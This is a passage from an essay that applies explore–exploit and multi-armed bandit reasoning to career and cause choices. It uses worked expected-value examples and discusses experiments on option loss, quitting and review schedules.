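Large differences between options are also the basis of 80,000 Hours' strongest argument for exploring. The group argues that some paths do 10 or 100 times as much good as others, so even a ten-year search for one would be worthwhile. If the new path did 10 times as much good, the remaining 30 years would achieve as much as 300 years on the old one.

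At first, the arithmetic looks very favourable to searching. Settling immediately gives 40 years' worth of impact. If the search produces nothing while it lasts and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected impact is 300*p* + 30(1 − *p*), which exceeds 40 when *p* is above 3.7%. A person with a 5% chance of finding a path ten times better should therefore search.

This counts good done forty years from now as equal to good done now. With the running example's discount factor of 0.9, the required chance rises to about 22%. Such a steep discount may be wrong for someone focused on impact, but the difference shows how much the argument depends on the weight given to later good.

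The person must also recognise the better path, which is harder if it is better only because of rare successes. Suppose someone tries ten paths for a year each, one of them is certain to be ten times as good, and the only sign of this is a success that comes in 2% of years. They have a 2% chance of spotting it, which is below even the 3.7% threshold. A long search makes sense for paths that show early signs of how good they are, such as rapid progress or strong interest from experts, or for paths that other people's results have already shown to be excellent. For other paths, the searcher may learn very little from ten years of looking.

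### A bad first year

Even in fields without rare jackpots, a good option can start badly. Such bad luck causes the rare, very large losses that Fan and Glynn found. In their work, regret has a heavy tail even when payoffs follow an ordinary bell curve.

Fan and Glynn trace the problem to some mistakes being harder to correct than others. A player who overrates a bad arm after lucky early results keeps choosing it and soon learns the truth, but a player who has given up on the best arm gets little evidence that would correct the mistake. Fan and Glynn also find that the algorithm performs worse when good and bad results come in streaks it wasn't designed for. Careers probably have such streaks, since one bad manager can spoil every project in a year.

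In *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, Panda and Agrawal (2026) extend the analysis to much broader classes of payoffs, including some heavy-tailed ones, and prove upper limits on the chance of a large loss. They note that in a clinical trial, such a loss could mean giving many patients the worse treatment.

Extra exploration makes these losses rarer, but it isn't always worthwhile. In the running example, suppose a good long shot has a one-in-four chance of yielding nothing in its first year, just as a bad one would. The trial is still worthwhile, with an expected payoff of 5.325 against 5 for staying put. But after a bad first year, the chance that the job is good is only about 6%, and leaving is the right decision. A quarter of the people whom the job would have suited will therefore leave without finding out. If good jobs started badly more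 than 40% of the time, a second year would be worthwhile. How long to persist therefore depends on how often people who eventually do well in a field start poorly, which someone can find out by asking them.

### Causes whose results nobody sees

People usually learn within a year or so whether they like a new job, but they may wait decades to learn whether their work on a cause helped, or may never learn. A campaigner can see a law pass without knowing whether it would have passed anyway. An organisation that tries to prevent a rare disaster will probably see no disaster whether or not its work made any difference.

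The basic bandit model assumes that the player sees the payoff of each arm they choose. Russo and Van Roy describe a separate line of research, partial monitoring, on problems where feedback is limited and the player may not observe the payoff at all. It classifies problems by how quickly regret must grow, given the feedback available. Someone choosing a cause could likewise ask what evidence a project will produce before asking how promising it is.

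If the long shot's payoff stays invisible, a year spent on it followed by a return to the sure job is worth only 4.7. An evaluation at the end of the year can make the trial worthwhile, but if it is the only evidence the person will ever get and is equally reliable for good and bad projects, it must be right at least 87% of the time. At 80% the evaluation is worth nothing, because four in five projects are bad and half of the projects that pass will be bad. Few evaluations of political or research projects are likely to be right 87% of the time.

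Delay does less damage if people can stop working on the project while they wait. If someone can do a year's work, return to the sure job and move back when good news arrives, the trial is worthwhile even if the news takes eleven years. If they have to stay in the long shot until the result arrives, the trial is worthwhile with a two-year wait but not with a three-year wait. A funder who can make a grant and do other things in the meantime is therefore much better placed to explore slow causes than someone who has to give up their job to work on one.

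## Does the framing excuse indecision or premature commitment?

The explore–exploit framing can excuse both indecision and premature commitment, because someone who keeps putting off a choice can call it exploring, and someone who is tired of looking can say it is time to exploit. The bandit model supports neither excuse. A player in a bandit problem pulls an arm every turn, so a person who stays in the sure job while thinking about the long shot is exploiting. The regret results also show that a good player never settles completely on one arm.

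### Options that nobody uses

Mihir Desai, a finance professor at Harvard, criticized indecision in *The Trouble with Optionality*, an essay for the student newspaper *The Harvard Crimson*. In finance, an option is a right to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. It limits its holder's losses, which lets them take risks they would otherwise avoid. In a radio interview published by WUWF (2017), Desai says that many young people talk about "maximizing optionality" and become obsessed with having options instead of using them to take risks. He calls such people "habitual acquirers of safety nets", as quoted by Moontower Meta, a blog that discusses the essay.

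The right to return to the sure job is a safety net of this kind. It is worth 0.6 to someone who uses it to try the long shot, and nothing to someone who never leaves. Keeping an option open can also lead to a loss. If keeping the long shot available takes 0.06 a year in courses and networking, someone who does this forever without trying the job loses 0.6, as much as they would have gained by trying it at the start.

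The comparison with finance has limits. Moontower Meta also quotes an argument that the world's net supply of optionality is zero, because someone has sold every option that someone else buys. If most people want to be buyers, they will tend to pay too much. That is true of traded contracts, but a graduate who learns statistics gains choices without taking any from others. Learning takes time, but the graduate may give up little if the skill is useful anyway. Desai's complaint applies best to a job or degree that someone takes only for the choices it leaves open. Desai bases it on years of watching young people, not on data about how their careers turned out.

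### Trials that cannot fail

A person can also start something new and still avoid finding out whether it suits them. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Alex Lawsen, who managed the organization's career advisers, calls this "not trying hard enough to fail". Someone who occasionally writes but never publishes can go two years without learning how good their writing is.

The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, recalls doing something similar in a research job. She didn't show colleagues her early drafts, and she delayed publication so that nobody would criticise her work. The job went fairly well, but she was never really open to finding out that she should do something else. Lawsen used to prepare less for exams than his classmates, so that a good mark would still leave open whether he could have got an astonishing one.

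In the running example, suppose someone spends a year in the long shot without learning anything, then tests it properly the next year. Even if the wasted year yields the usual 0.2 on average, the plan is worth 5.24 instead of 5.6. With two wasted years it is worth 4.92, which is less than the 5 from never trying.

Lawsen advises people to try very hard at an option and to count the trial as a success only if it goes extremely well and they enjoy it. If it goes merely fine, they should move on to the next option. He adds that underconfident people should look for evidence from managers and colleagues, because they may never feel that they are excelling. This high bar suits someone who still has several promising options to test, but is less suitable for someone with few alternatives, and if they apply it after three months, it will rule out many good options that start slowly.

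### Half-finished projects

People can also avoid producing a result by switching projects too readily. One charity founder used to spend months on a project, then leave it unfinished for something that seemed more valuable. Ten half-finished projects turned out to be worth less than one finished project. The founder now recommends choosing carefully for about a year, then concentrating on that choice for four years, with reviews only at set points.

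Some reluctance to switch projects is justified. Suppose a project takes four years and yields nothing until the end. With one year left, one more year of work yields its full value, while a year on a new four-year project contributes only a quarter of that project's value. The new project must therefore be more than four times as valuable to justify switching immediately. With two years left, it must be more than twice as valuable. People who are proud of ignoring sunk costs can forget that, because of past work, the current project will take less time to finish.

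One reader objected that someone who spends four years on meat substitutes and then decides that AI policy matters more may find it hard to switch, so it might be better to build transferable skills or spend longer choosing. The founder replied that employers often value an impressive result from an unrelated field more than general experience such as consulting. In the founder's experience, people who build general skills with the idea of doing good later often drift away from that goal before they do much.

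The first part of this reply is plausible for jobs such as management, but less so for work that needs specialised training. The second part may confuse cause and effect, since people who put off doing good may have been less committed to begin with. The founder also admits that the numbers are debatable and suggests that six months and three years might be better.

### Paying to keep doors open

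Laboratory experiments support part of Desai's complaint. In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) had people play a computer game with three doors and 100 clicks. Each click inside a room paid a few cents on average, and moving to another room used a click. For some players, any door they ignored for 15 clicks disappeared for good. These players changed rooms about 17 times, compared with about 7 for players whose doors were permanent.

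All three rooms paid the same on average, so the best plan was to pick one and stay there. Players with disappearing doors earned 14% less than this plan would have given them, and the others earned 8% less. But the players didn't know the rooms were equal and had to move between them to find out. Shin and Ariely accept that the losses in this experiment are not evidence of irrationality.

Shin and Ariely's later experiments are harder to explain as learning. Some players were told that the doors had equal average payoffs, and they still switched more when doors could disappear. In another version, players could bring back a vanished door at any time for free, so losing it did them no harm. They still switched about 10 times, compared with 6 for players with permanent doors. Only 91 people took part in that experiment, across five versions of the game, so the exact figures are uncertain.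 Shin and Ariely conclude that people dislike seeing an option disappear, whether or not they need the flexibility.

People do let options go when they can see that some are better. In *When to Walk Away*, Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009) gave 32 people nine doors and 300 clicks. Players whose doors could vanish kept about four to six to the end when all the doors gave the same average reward, but only one to three when some gave five times as much as others. Someone torn between two equally good graduate programmes may therefore give up the most to keep both open, although it hardly matters which one they choose.

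Keeping several options can also be sensible if the current one may get worse. In *Foraging for Alternatives*, Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014) told 63 students that payoffs would fall as they used a room in some games, and rise or stay level in others, though the games were all alike. The threat of losing a room increased switching in every game, but much more when students expected payoffs to fall and so would have most needed an alternative.

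But real change doesn't fully explain the habit. In *Aversion to Option Loss in a Restless Bandit Task*, Navarro, Tran and Baz (2018) recruited 700 people online to play games with six options. Average payoffs were fixed in some games and drifted in others. When neglected options could vanish, people typically finished with three or four still available, while a computer model that learned from the same kind of payoffs kept one or two and made better choices. People kept too many even when payoffs were fixed. Navarro and colleagues suggest that this may be a reasonable precaution for people who know they can't plan far ahead. It may be more reasonable for careers, which are much harder to plan than a game of 50 clicks.

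### Committing too soon

The opposite mistake is to stop looking before there is enough evidence. One mathematics graduate had heard that organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways of doing good, were short of talented people, and wanted to work for them. The graduate let their grades slip, gave up political work and learned few skills that other employers wanted. In 2018 they applied for about seven jobs, all in the movement, and reached the final stage four times but got none of them. They started their first proper job, as a data analyst in the British civil service, almost three years after graduating. They were much happier there and were soon promoted.

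In bandit terms, the graduate committed to an arm they had hardly played. From years of volunteering and praise from senior people, they had learned little about whether anyone would hire them. They also had nothing to compare that path with. They discovered which of their abilities were unusual only in the civil service, because there they could see how good other analysts were at the same tasks.

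Blaming the explore–exploit framing for this would be unfair. 80,000 Hours was advising readers to keep their options open and have backup plans, and the graduate later blamed a simplified message that had spread through the movement. Following the written advice would probably have helped. But the case shows how easily someone can rely on other people's confidence instead of testing an option themselves.

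Rankings can have the same effect. Lawsen says some people see technical AI safety research at the top of 80,000 Hours' list of careers and conclude that they must do it. Some persist for years despite being badly suited to it, while others correctly rule themselves out but then wrongly decide they have nothing to offer. A ranking summarises what an organisation has learned about careers in general, which saves readers a lot of exploration. But readers can't learn from it how well they would do the work themselves, which Lawsen thinks usually matters more than the difference between the top few careers.

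### Which mistake is more common?

The best direct test of when people quit is *When to Keep Trying and When to Let Go*, by Sukhov, Dubey and colleagues. They recruited 3,632 people for a game with 100 button presses. Each button had its own unknown chance of giving a point. Players could switch to a new button at any time without penalty, but could never go back to an old one.

The optimal strategy never leaves a button that has succeeded every time, and drops one as soon as its failures equal its successes. Otherwise, the decision depends on how many presses remain. A button with two successes and one failure is worth leaving if at least 12 presses remain, while one with nine successes and one failure is worth leaving only if at least 1,385 remain.

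People tried about the right number of buttons, 8 to 11 on average, compared with about 9 for the optimal strategy in a similar game. Their main mistake was staying too long with bad ones. When a button had failed two more times than it had succeeded, they kept it about half the time. The true tendency may be stronger, because the analysis left out anyone who stayed with a button after 20 more failures than successes. People also made a smaller mistake in the other direction, becoming slightly more likely to leave middling buttons as the game neared its end, when settling makes most sense.

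New buttons were free and appeared at once, whereas a new job may require months of searching and a move to another city. Some of the players' reluctance to quit may be a habit that serves them well elsewhere. But the habit is harmful when the evidence is clear. In the running example, someone who learns that the long shot has failed and stays two more years loses the whole benefit of having tried it.

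*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016) found signs of the same reluctance in real decisions. As NBER's *To Change, or Not to Change?* (2016) explains, Levitt used his website to invite undecided people to toss a virtual coin. Their questions ranged from whether to divorce to whether to change their hair colour. Months later, those who had made a change said they were substantially happier than those who hadn't.

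That comparison alone proves little, because people with a good job offer are both more likely to resign and more likely to be happy afterwards. The coin toss avoids this problem because it sorted people at random. People whose coin landed on change were more likely to make one, and on important questions they were happier six months later than those whose coin landed on staying as they were. This difference is good evidence that changing helped. If undecided people had been judging their situations without bias, we would expect change to help about as often as it hurt.

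The result applies to people who were already close to leaving and willing to consult a coin, so it gives a contented employee no reason to resign. It also depends on self-reported happiness, and people who had just left a job had a motive to believe they had done the right thing. Six months may be too short for some regrets to appear, and happiness is only part of what matters to someone choosing a cause.

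These studies suggest that people more often stay too long with a poor option than give up too early on a good one. This doesn't simply favor exploring over committing, because indecision can also keep people in a poor option, as when someone spends two years wondering whether to leave a job. The door and button experiments may reflect the same dislike of losing an option for good, which leads people to keep too many options when they have several and to hold on to a poor one when they have no other.

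### Deciding in advance what would count

One remedy is to write down, before a trial begins, which results would lead to staying and which to leaving. If no realistic result would change the decision, the trial can't inform it. Writing the rule down guards against half-hearted trials, because the person must plan to produce a result clear enough to judge. It also guards against staying too long, because they can't quietly lower the standard later. The players in Sukhov and colleagues' game kept bad buttons even though they could see each button's record on the screen, so having the facts is evidently not enough. The study didn't test whether a rule written in advance would have helped.

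The method works badly when people don't know what a good start looks like. Where successes are rare, a rule to leave after a run of failures would drive out most of the people who should stay. The method can also miss things the person didn't think to ask about. Someone testing whether they are good at research may discover that they are but can't bear working alone. The written result should therefore settle only the question it was meant for, leaving the person free to quit for other reasons.

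### Stopping when nothing changes

Bye's *How much career exploration is enough?* suggests that people who can't stop researching their options keep a spreadsheet. Each week, they write down how likely they are to choose each option, with the figures adding up to 100%. Large changes from week to week mean that they are still learning. If no new information has changed the figures for several weeks, and they don't expect any to soon, they should probably stop researching and commit to an option for a set period, whether their leading option is at 60% or 95%.

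This is a good defence against waiting for a certainty that will never come, but the figures can also stop changing because the person keeps consulting the same kind of evidence. In the running example, reading never changes the 20% chance that the long shot is good. The figures would be steady from the first week, and someone who then committed to the sure job would miss a trial worth 0.6. Before stopping, it helps to ask whether a different kind of test, such as a short project or unpaid leave, could still change the ranking.

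If two options are almost equally good, minor new information will keep reversing their ranking, but choosing the worse one would make very little difference. A person can then reasonably stop exploring while the ranking is still changing.

### Setting dates for review

Fixed review dates guard against both mistakes. Between reviews, people can work without reopening the question after every bad week, but they have to consider leaving at each review. Bye recommends a review about once a year, with more research only if something has changed or a much better option has appeared. The charity founder would start with a review every six months and gradually lengthen the gap to three years.

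The right interval between reviews depends on how quickly evidence arrives. Suppose the long shot's result is clear after one year, but the person has promised not to reconsider for four. If it fails, they spend three more years on it unnecessarily, and the value of the trial falls from 5.6 to about 4.62, which is worse than never trying. If a project shows nothing until its fourth year, annual reviews would mostly reflect the person's mood, though the person could still check whether the project had met its intermediate goals and whether its original rationale still held.

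Scheduled reviews can also come too late. If a funder withdraws or a new law makes a campaign pointless, the person should reconsider at once, so it helps to list in advance the events that would trigger an early review. A review also achieves little if leaving has already become too difficult. Someone who expects their skills to become more specialised each year should hold the most serious review early, while they can still act on it.
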